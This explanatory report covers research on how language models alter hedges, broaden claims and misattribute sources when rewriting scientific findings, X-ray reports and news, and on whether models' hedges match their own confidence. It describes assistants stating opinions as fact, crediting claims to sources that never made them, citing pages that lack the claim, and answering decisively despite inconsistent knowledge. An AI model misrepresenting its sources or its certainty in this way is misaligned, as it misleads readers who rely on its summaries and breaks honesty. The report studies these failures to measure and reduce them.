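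The two teams counted different things. Belem and colleagues' 2 to 5% covers every sentence in the X-ray reports, most of which express no doubt. Du and colleagues counted only phrases that carried a marker, in documents averaging 572 words that the models had to condense or recast. When Belem and colleagues tested the most hedged X-ray sentences individually, certainty rose in 25 to 30% of rewrites, which is much closer to Du and colleagues' figures. Those higher figures also need some caution. Software labelled the phrases, and two reviewers who checked a sample found 82% of the labels correct. More than a third of the labelled phrases were flat denials such as "no evidence of", so part of the measured loss isn't a loss of doubt.

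### Repeated rewriting

A claim about AI may pass from a report to a press summary to a newsletter, and then a chatbot may summarize it again. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of these sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty hardly changed in any model. In one chain, the wording about fluid around the lungs changed from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present".

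The X-ray sentences had about three times as many epistemic markers per hundred words as the findings, so there were more markers that could be lost. The team suggests this may explain the difference but hasn't tested it.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100-step chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash, using a looser instruction that each copy of the model share the important parts of a text with the next. One text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, in which the researchers had marked 26 details. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. Names and places tended to last, while percentages, quotations, hedges and attributions disappeared quickly.

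In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan argues that its budget is likely to increase, and points to an earlier project that overran by 40%. Many claims about AI's future also have a speaker with a known position, a hedge and a reason. The chains tended to remove these kinds of detail.

In Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewriting chains, tentative texts became firmer and emphatic ones softer, so both drifted towards moderate confidence. In the X-ray chains, confidence only rose, perhaps because the model, the instruction and the number of steps were all different. If writing about AI also drifted towards moderate confidence, a confident prediction of doom and a cautious survey would end up sounding about equally sure, and readers couldn't tell which had originally been more certain.

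### Possible causes

Belem and colleagues tested four explanations for the distortion. The simplest is chance, since a model normally picks each word with some randomness. When the team removed the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, and most of the extra changes were upward.

Models may also raise certainty because they cut hedges first when shortening a sentence. Shorter rewrites did gain certainty more often, but several models still raised it in roughly half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length.

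Models may have picked up some of this from journalism, but they seem to do more than reproduce the average journalist's habits. Earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that about 30% of scientific findings are strengthened in media coverage written by people. Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on published news sentences about the same 397 findings. Certainty differed from the paper in 23.9% of those sentences, compared with 44.3 to 75.3% of the models' news versions.

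The comparison isn't controlled, however. Journalists may have had more context than a single sentence, and they wrote for their own editors and readers instead of rewriting one line on request. The choice of examples may also have favoured journalists, because the team kept only news sentences that human raters had matched closely to the finding, which probably excluded some of the loosest reporting. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions. In any case, news conventions can't explain the changes in plain paraphrases.

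Models' agreement with a scientific claim had little relation to whether they made it sound more or less certain. The researchers asked models how far they supported each claim, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found a correlation of about −0.1. If that holds for more contested subjects, a model's own estimate of AI risk would be little help in predicting how it rewrites someone else's. Post-training, which may reward decisive answers, is still a possible cause of the changes, but this study didn't test it.

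### Asking a model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce these distortions by adding three instructions to the prompt, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three in place, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions. The first two instructions reduced both increases and decreases in certainty. Only the third removed most of the bias toward greater certainty, leaving increases and decreases nearly balanced.

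Errors that balance on average can still mislead individual readers. In the invented case of ten sentences, suppose the instruction leaves two sentences too certain and two too doubtful. The errors cancel on average, so a test that looked only at the average would miss them, even though four of the ten sentences misstate the certainty of their source. Someone who asks for a summary of one forecast about AI sees only one version of it, so an opposite error elsewhere doesn't correct a mistake in that summary.

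Preventing errors requires comparing each rewrite with its source. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second program reject rewrites that change the certainty, or training models on rewrites that keep it, but they tested neither. Some of the remaining 40% may also be noise from the judge, which no instruction to the writer could remove.

Du and colleagues got similar results when they instructed models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The models preserved the original level of certainty in 56 to 63% of cases when summarising for clinicians, but in only 43 to 48% when rewriting for patients, who are less able to check the claims. Failure to recognise a hedge doesn't seem to be the main problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level 78% of the time when asked how certain a short passage was, but kept that level in at most 63% of cases when writing, even with the extra instruction.

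### Broader claims in summaries

A summary can keep every "may" and still overstate its source by making the claim cover more people, places or times. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted three kinds of broad claim:

- A generic applies a result to a whole category without saying how many members it covers. "Most of the forecasters we asked expect delays" becomes "Forecasters expect delays" (an invented example).
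- A present-tense claim turns what happened in one study into a standing truth. In an example from Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, "The treatment was effective in this study" becomes "The treatment is effective".
- An action-guiding claim turns a description into advice, as when a finding that patients benefit from a therapy becomes a recommendation to use it.

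The models are old by now. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest were tested in March 2025. Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 already contained a broad claim of at least one kind. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, after a plain request and after one that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
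|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to be accurate, every model they tried this on except Claude overgeneralized more. They wonder whether the request works like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility, that models overuse generics because the models rate them as more credible than people do. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion slightly with general instructions, so the backfiring may be specific to the older models or the wording that Peters and Chin-Yee used.

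The two studies also found opposite effects from turning off randomness in the models' output. It cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% in the summaries but increased certainty distortion in the rewrites. The studies measured different things in different models, but a user can't count on that setting as a remedy.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not detectably broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because odds are not probabilities. If 25% of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim (an invented figure), odds 4.85 times as high would mean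 that 62% of the models' summaries did, about two and a half times the share. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press offices have stronger reasons to exaggerate.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study detects departures from a text's wording but doesn't distinguish unwarranted exaggerations from reasonable inferences. Abstracts are unusually cautious, and scientists claim much more in the discussion sections of their papers. Readers expect a summary to do some interpreting, so some of the apparent errors may reflect the difference in genre between a summary and the text it summarizes.

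The objection is a good one about whether the broader claims are true, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess that. They assessed whether summaries were faithful to their sources, where the objection has less force. The experts wrote useful summaries without broadening the claims, though Grawitch regards their digest as another narrow benchmark. Grawitch also used the study's three prompts to have two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarise the study itself, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. Grawitch acknowledges that a test of two models on one article can't overturn results from 4,900 summaries, but the rates in the table may well be out of date.

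### From science and medicine to AI's future

None of these studies used forecasts about AI, which in some respects seem more likely to be distorted than scientific findings. Belem and colleagues suspect that models distort findings more than X-ray sentences because the training data contained similar general claims, and the models reuse familiar phrasings. People have written a great deal about whether AI will take jobs or end humanity, so models have plenty of familiar phrasings to reuse, many of them dramatic.

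Forecasts may also contain more hedges for a model to remove, since predictions about how AI will affect work or politics have more in common with social science than with mathematics. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in journals from different fields. The model rated claims weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences.

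*SciZoom* (2026) provides a little evidence from writing about AI itself. It counted ten common hedging words, including "may" and "suggest", in abstracts on machine learning and language processing. Their frequency fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into use. Models may have removed hedges when researchers used them to polish abstracts, but a change in academic fashion could also explain the drop. These abstracts also report results rather than predictions, so the same pattern may not hold for speculative claims.

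The same rate of distortion would probably do more harm to forecasts than to research findings. If a rewrite drops the "may" from "the drug may reduce pain", a reader can still look up the trial. But if it drops the "may" from "AI may do most office work by 2035" (a constructed example), the sentence asserts something that no one can yet know. A rewrite can also drop a forecast's condition, such as the one about scientific progress in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The judge that Belem and colleagues used could miss that omission, because it compares how confidently two texts state their main finding.

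Scientists usually report their own findings, writing "we found", while an article about AI's future often reports somebody else's prediction. A faithful rewrite of such an article has to keep that person's name as well as the doubt. Of the tests described here, only the library article test tracked named speakers and their claims through repeated rewriting, and it used one text and one model.

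## How AI assistants attribute claims in answers about the news

An AI assistant that answers a question about the news often searches the web, draws on several pages and links to them, whereas a model that rewrites a pasted article works from one text that the user already has. The assistant has to choose its sources, keep track of which page each claim came from, and show whether a sentence is a fact or someone's opinion. One of the largest tests of how well assistants do this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a BBC-led study from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

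### The broadcasters' study

For the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Typical questions were "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "Is climate change getting better?" Some broadcasters added questions about local news. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the broadcasters used the free versions of the assistants and collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) by DW, Germany's international broadcaster, which took part in the study. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

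The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31%, while 20% had major problems with accuracy. The sourcing figures differed greatly between assistants:

| Assistant | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

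Gemini had issues more often than the other three assistants, which raises the overall averages. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three had sourcing issues in an average of 18% of their answers and issues of any kind in about 35%. Gemini had issues of any kind in 76% of its answers.

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), adds "45% of the time" to that title, which overstates the study's ratings much as models overstate the papers they summarise. Only 20% of answers had a major accuracy issue. The other 25 points came from answers without one, and the worst problem in some of those may have been a missing link.

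The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. That is mostly good for news, because the questions usually have answers. But nobody knows the answer to "Will AI take over by 2040?", so an assistant that rarely refuses has to express that uncertainty in its answer.

### Interested judges and older models

Journalists at each broadcaster rated how the assistants had used that broadcaster's content. They knew the content well, which helped them notice claims falsely attributed to it. But they also had a stake in the outcome, since the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to act on AI and the news. The study also had no human comparison. If reporters had answered the same questions and the same raters had judged them, some of their answers would surely have had significant issues too.

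The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's content, which few ordinary users do, and this request probably caused some of the errors. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's answer repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there. Gemini would probably have been less likely to invent the credit if the prompt hadn't asked for CBC material. But the test was easier than real use in one way, because many of the broadcasters lifted technical blocks that normally keep assistants off their sites.

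The study's biggest limitation is its age, because companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants and performance can change within months. An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in more than half of answers. Gizmodo reports that between the two studies, Copilot's sourcing improved the most and Gemini's didn't improve.

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a search in December 2026 found no second round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. It also reported that 10% of people use chatbots for news, up from the 7% of online news consumers that the EBU reported a year earlier. More people now depend on these answers, but nobody has a current error rate on the same scale. The kinds of error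 will probably change less than the percentages.

### Opinions stated as facts

Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, sort the errors into types and illustrate each with answers from the study. The examples show what an error looks like but not how common it is. (The parallel examples about AI in the rest of this section are invented.)

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. A reader could have followed the citation to Vondra, but the sentence itself flattened the attribution by presenting his opinion as fact.

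Assistants can make the same error when they cite interviews with the heads of AI companies. Suppose a chief executive says in an interview that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. If an assistant answers "AI will cure most diseases within ten years" and links to the interview, it has cited its source correctly but hasn't told the reader that this is the hope of someone who sells AI.

AI assistants can also present official explanations as undisputed. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's account that they matched what trading partners charged, without mentioning that several economists had disputed it. Similarly, when an AI company explains why its next model will be safe, it may be right and may know more than anyone else, but readers need to know that the assurance comes from the company.

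Some judgments in assistants' answers have no identifiable source. ChatGPT wrote that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", and Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist object that this made the assistant sound like an authority on the subject. An answer that calls a new model "a turning point on the road to superintelligence" would have the same fault. If no source made the judgment, the assistant would have to present it as its own assessment, with reasons, or leave it out.

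### Opinions credited to the wrong person

Gemini and Copilot each treated a broadcaster as the author of someone else's opinion. Gemini counted Sweden's SVT among the "critics" of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, although the criticism wasn't SVT's. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with an analysis of how climate change raises the risk of fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.

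Most people encounter predictions about AI through journalism, so this mistake matters for them too. "According to the BBC, AI will eliminate most office jobs" reads like a finding from the BBC's own careful reporting. If the BBC only interviewed a consultant who thinks so, the answer gives the consultant's opinion the BBC's credibility and attributes a forecast to the BBC that it never made.

An attribution can also describe the right person in a misleading way. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Ukraine's President Zelensky doesn't wear suits, without mentioning that the commentator is a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance. An answer about AI would have the same flaw if it called someone "an analyst" without mentioning that they had invested heavily in the company under discussion. It would pass a simple check for attribution, since it attributes the view to somebody, but it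 would omit the fact a reader would most want when judging that view.

### Links to pages that lack the claim

A link implies that readers can verify a claim, but the linked page often doesn't support it. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures for China's exports that appeared on neither of the two pages it cited. Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the page it cited contained no such description.

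These errors are hard to notice without opening the linked page, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). A sentence such as "Researchers expect human-level AI by 2034", linked to a real survey that contains no such date, would look well supported to most readers. It could do more harm than the same sentence without a link, which would give readers less reason to believe it.

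A cited page can also contain the number in a sentence without supporting the sentence. ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a judgment, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. The answer implies a share of 11%, but the share was 86% among the events researchers could assess. Surveys about AI can be misreported in the same way, because often only some of the respondents answer a given question. If 60 of 600 respondents saw a question about extinction and 30 of them called it a serious risk, reporting "30 of 600 experts" would imply a share of 5%, when it was 50% of those asked.

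Perplexity presented a lack of coverage as a denial by the Georgian broadcaster GPB. GPB had asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. The answer noted that GPB's website, 1tv.ge, had no information on this, then concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

Company documents about AI leave many questions unanswered. A safety report might describe tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks but not discuss whether it could copy itself to another computer. If an assistant then wrote, "According to the company, the model cannot copy itself," it would attribute a reassuring claim to a company that never made it. This mistake is especially easy to make about future risks, because few documents discuss them in detail. An assistant answering faithfully would say that the report doesn't address the question.

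AI assistants can also present old news as current. Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC page from 2006. The page supported the claim when it was published, but the answer didn't indicate how old it was. Forecasts about AI can go out of date much sooner. One shifted by thirteen years between two consecutive surveys by Grace and colleagues.

### Satire, marketing and propaganda

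When Dutch broadcasters asked about the same alleged salute, Perplexity linked to *De Speld*, a satirical news site, without saying that it was satire. An answer for Radio France on why people hate Tesla drew on a humorous column and reported that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. Readers of the column could tell from where it appeared that it was a joke, but the answer left out that context.

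Writing about AI includes much satire, along with short stories and imagined histories of the coming decades. Some of these copy the form of a news report or a government inquiry, with dates and invented officials. If an assistant summarised one of them as "In 2031 an AI system disabled the power grid of three countries", most readers would notice the error because of the date. The summary "Experts warn that an AI system could disable the power grid of three countries" would be much harder to catch. Its hedge and attribution are both false, since no expert gave the warning.

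Serious sources also differ in how much readers should rely on them. ChatGPT used a Reddit discussion to answer a question about East German voters. Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to a conversation with Gemini. When DW asked what the chipmaker Nvidia is famous for, half of Gemini's sources came from Nvidia, and DW's rater thought the answer read like a press release. The Nvidia question is the example in the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* most closely related to the AI industry.

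A good answer about AI may well need to cite companies that have a stake in the subject, because they know things about their unreleased models that outsiders don't. But when a company's announcement, a survey of researchers and an anonymous forum post appear as three identical links behind one sentence, a reader may think that three independent sources support the claim, even if the forum post merely repeats the announcement.

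Reports newer than the broadcasters' study have concentrated on which sources assistants use. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported a finding by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, that chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) had described a similar problem in July. For the Hungarian edition of Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026), researchers tested which sources ten AI systems make visible when people ask about news and politics. A list of outlets can't replace the ratings in the broadcasters' study, because it doesn't show whether an answer warned readers that an outlet is run by the Russian state or cited it without comment beside a news agency.

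### Naming the author of a quotation

In one of the broadcasters' examples, ChatGPT said Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". Those were the words of Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, and the page ChatGPT cited named her. One example can't show whether models tend to get speakers wrong. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this with thousands of quotations.

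The researchers gave eleven models isolated quotations and no web access. One prompt asked for the author. Another asked only for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written, to see whether the model would mention the author unprompted. The main set had 7,964 quotations by 2,968 people, with equal numbers from Black and White men and women. The researchers matched the groups for fame, estimated from the number of Google results for each name.

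Even when asked directly, the best models named the right author only about a quarter of the time (26.7% for GPT-5.1), and several models were right less than 10% of the time. Most of the authors weren't household names, with the typical one having around 100,000 Google results, and models were more accurate for more famous authors. The models also ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. An assistant that can search for the exact words should do much better.

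When the prompt asked about context, GPT-5.1 named the right author in 13% of cases, a wrong one in 29%, and nobody in about 58%. The names it gave were therefore wrong more than twice as often as right, which suggests that more attribution is not always better. When a model lacks the information to identify who wrote a line, leaving the author out does less harm than guessing, although many tests of models reward a guess over an answer of "I don't know."

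Ignorance isn't the whole explanation, however. In another version of the test, Berman and colleagues added five quotations with their authors to the prompt, one of them the quotation in question. The model then had the right name in front of it. These are averages across the four groups of authors:

| Model | Named nobody, author not supplied | Failed to name the right author, author supplied |
|---|---|---|
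| GPT-5.1 | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 34% | 5% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 37% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 21% |

Supplying the author's name solved most of the problem for GPT-5.1 and Kimi, but the other two models still left the author out or named someone else in a fifth of cases. The test may exaggerate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the instructions limited answers to one sentence and a summary of context doesn't strictly need an author. Berman and colleagues don't claim that leaving the name out is wrong, and are more concerned with whose names are left out.

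When models weren't given the author, they omitted the names of White men about 10 percentage points less often than those of Black men or White women, and 15 points less often than those of Black women. The matching makes fame an unlikely explanation, though Google results are only a rough measure of fame. Giving models the author reduced these gaps but didn't remove them in every model.

Nobody has run this test on quotations about AI. If the results carry over, a model working from memory would be more likely to correctly attribute a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton than an equally good one from a little-known forecaster. The forecaster's prediction could then reach readers with no name or the wrong one. Giving the model the article containing the prediction would probably help a great deal, as it did for GPT-5.1, but the Zelensky quotation was misattributed even though the cited page gave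 the correct name.

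## Whether a model's hedges match its own confidence

When a model answers a question from memory, there is no source text to compare its hedges with. Researchers can instead compare them with the model's intrinsic confidence, which they estimate from its other answers to the same question.

### Estimating confidence from repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this comparison into a measurement. They took a statement from a model's answer, put the same question to the model K more times, and had a second model judge which of the new answers contradicted the statement. The intrinsic confidence in a statement A is then

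$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict } A}{K}$$

They compared each answer with K = 20 further answers. Suppose a model answers that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 15 of the 20 further answers agree while five give another year (these numbers are invented). The model's confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. "I think he was born in 1961" and "August 4, 1961" both count as agreement, because neither the hedge nor the extra detail contradicts the year.

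"Confidence" here means only consistency and implies nothing about what a model feels or believes. The judging is reliable, at least for short factual answers. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own verdicts.

### The faithfulness score

Comparing a model's hedges with its confidence also requires expressing the wording as a number. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would give to a statement judging only by the answer. An unhedged statement scores about 1. A judge model estimates decisiveness, and surveys of how people read hedges provide a check. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) uses a survey in which the median reading was 20% for "unlikely", 70% for "likely" and "probably", and 95% for "almost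 certain".

The faithfulness of an answer with N statements is one minus the average gap between the two numbers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

In the Obama example, "He was born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. "He was probably born in 1961" has a decisiveness of 0.70, which is much closer to the confidence, so it scores 0.95. Needless doubt also lowers the score. If all 20 further answers had agreed on 1961, the version with "probably" would have scored only 0.70.

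A model that never hedges could get a high average on easy questions because its answers to them rarely vary. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and give every band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, which they treat as the baseline.

Even with this correction, a model that put "probably" in front of every answer, whatever its confidence, would score 0.71, because the gaps would average 0.29 across the ten bands. A score around 0.7 can therefore come from well-chosen hedges or indiscriminate ones, and telling them apart requires checking how the model's hedging varies with its confidence.

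### Judging a forecast before its date

Researchers can check the faithfulness of a forecast about 2035 now, but they can't check its calibration until then. If a model says that AI will do most office work by 2035, and 13 of 20 further answers agree while seven say it won't (invented numbers), its confidence is 0.65. "Probably" therefore fits well, but "certainly" doesn't.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that this also makes the goal achievable in principle. A model may be unable to tell which of its answers are true, but its wording only has to match its own confidence, which is internal to the model. By this standard, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means it might well give a conflicting one.

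The weakness is that a model can get a perfect score for asserting a groundless claim without hedging, provided all 20 further answers repeat it. This might happen if its training text contained the same dramatic prediction thousands of times. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them. That remedy works for birth dates, which someone can look up, but it helps much less with the year in which AI will outperform every human worker, because nobody has that knowledge.

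The score also ignores attribution. A model that always restates one executive's prediction as fact counts as faithfully calibrated, even though it never says whose prediction it is. The standard can therefore test only how a model marks certainty, and only against the model's own confidence.

### Decisive answers whatever the confidence

Yona and colleagues tested five models from the Gemini and GPT families on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well the models' hedging matched their confidence. When simply asked for an answer, the models never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure people and works. Even in the best cases, hedges were only weakly related to confidence. Models hedged some answers that they gave consistently,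 while also stating without a hedge answers that they often contradicted.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. The tasks included trivia, school science, mathematics, common-sense reasoning, spotting false statements and recognising questions that have no answer. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. As before, the main failure was that many answers had a decisiveness near 1 however much the model's other answers varied. Even with the best of five prompts for each dataset, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62, and the wording of the instruction made little difference.

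One might expect methods that improve ordinary calibration to help here too. The *MetaFaith* team tried three of them on four models and four tasks, adding each to a simple instruction to express uncertainty:

| Method | Faithfulness scores |
|---|---|
| Simple instruction only | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| With temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence by one factor fitted to known answers | 0.47 to 0.69 |
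| With Fact-and-Reflection, which has the model list facts and reflect before giving its confidence | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| With SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant words | 0.10 to 0.17 |

Temperature scaling helped in half of the 16 combinations and never lowered a score by more than 0.04. The other two methods lowered scores severely. Liu and colleagues conclude that matching the truth and matching the model's own confidence are different goals. That general point is sound, but the size of the drop calls for some caution because SAR is a method for estimating uncertainty, not for wording answers. Part of its low score may therefore come from a change in the confidence estimate rather than from worse hedging.

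### Telling a model that it knows itself

The same team had more success with "metacognitive" prompts, which tell a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The version that worked best also gave examples of hedging language. A strong model wrote the prompts from a template, and the researchers placed them in the system instructions of the model under test. This takes far fewer resources than further training, which other researchers have used to improve hedging.

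Across 14 models, the prompts raised average faithfulness by up to 0.30 over no instruction and up to 0.24 over the simple instruction. The largest relative gain was 61%, and accuracy barely changed. People preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time.

In the four models tested with and without the flattering description, the hedging advice alone accounted for between half and nearly four-fifths of the improvement. On questions about obscure people and works, for example, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the simple instruction, 0.68 to 0.69 with prompts that contained only the hedging advice, and 0.75 when the description of the model was added.

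The loophole in the score makes it hard to tell how much of the gain reflects better matching. A score of 0.75 is only slightly above the 0.71 a model would get by putting "probably" in front of everything. Liu and Cohan later gave a similar prompt to four models and found that the average confidence behind the models' various hedges became more alike. We would expect this if the prompts made models hedge more without making them choose their hedges better, although it doesn't prove that this happened. The preference test doesn't show whether matching improved either, since people may like a modest tone whether or not it is warranted.

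When someone asks about AI's future, such a prompt would probably lead the model to make fewer predictions without hedging. It might also lead the model to add "probably" to claims it makes consistently, and a reader couldn't tell those from the other hedged claims.

### What "probably" means to a model

All of these scores depend on how people read hedges. A model could use "perhaps" differently from most people and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence, because a regular user could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan tested whether models are consistent in this weaker sense.

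They define the marker internal confidence of a word or phrase as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that marker on a given task. For a marker E that appears in S sentences,

$$\text{MIC}(E) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \text{ contains } E}\text{conf}(s)$$

Liu and Cohan calculated this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one marker per sentence, and treated the absence of a hedge as a marker of its own. These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model:

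| Marker | Obscure facts | Spotting false answers | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

A model's confidence depends more on the task than on the hedging word it uses. Qwen's confidence was higher when it used "possibly" on science questions than when it used "probably" on obscure facts. On obscure facts, its confidence was slightly higher with "might" than with "likely", the reverse of how people read the two words. Someone who learned what Qwen's hedges meant from its science answers would therefore misjudge its answers about little-known films.

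To measure this across all the models, Liu and Cohan estimated each marker's value from one set of questions and used it to predict the model's confidence in sentences from another. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, when both sets came from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different datasets. An error of 0.29 is larger than the difference between the probabilities people assign to "likely" and "almost certain".

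Averages also hide some strange individual cases. For example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether the handball player and coach Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although all its other answers supported the statement.

Even if the values shift, the order of the markers might stay the same, with "probably" always above "possibly". Liu and Cohan measured rank consistency on a scale where 1 means the same order on every dataset and 0 means no relation. With all sentences included, the order was mostly consistent, with a median score of 0.77 across the 13 models. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When they removed the unhedged sentences, the median fell to 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, GPT-5 from 0.83 to 0.33, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, improved slightly.

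Part of the fall may be noise, because the markers' values lie so close together that a small error in one can change their order. But that closeness is also a problem for readers, because words that should express different degrees of doubt express nearly the same one. When a model writes "AI will possibly automate most research by 2040" in one answer and "AI will probably automate most research by 2040" in another, a reader may learn very little about the model's confidence from the difference.

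Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar pattern using a different method in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They defined a marker's value as the share of answers containing it that were correct. Across seven models and seven question-answering datasets, a value calculated from one part of a dataset was off by an average of 8.2 percentage points when applied to the rest of that dataset, and by 17.7 points when applied to another dataset. The markers' rank consistency averaged just 0.21.

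The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. These numbers were off by 16.6 points on average, so hedges were a better guide than numbers on familiar material and a slightly worse one elsewhere. The results agree with Liu and Cohan's, which makes it less likely that either set is an artefact of how confidence was measured. Only Liu and Cohan's definition can be used for forecasts, because the other requires known answers.

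### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "maybe I should check" in their intermediate steps, and a reader could take these as signs of real doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such phrases reflect real doubt, using seven models and five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other fields.

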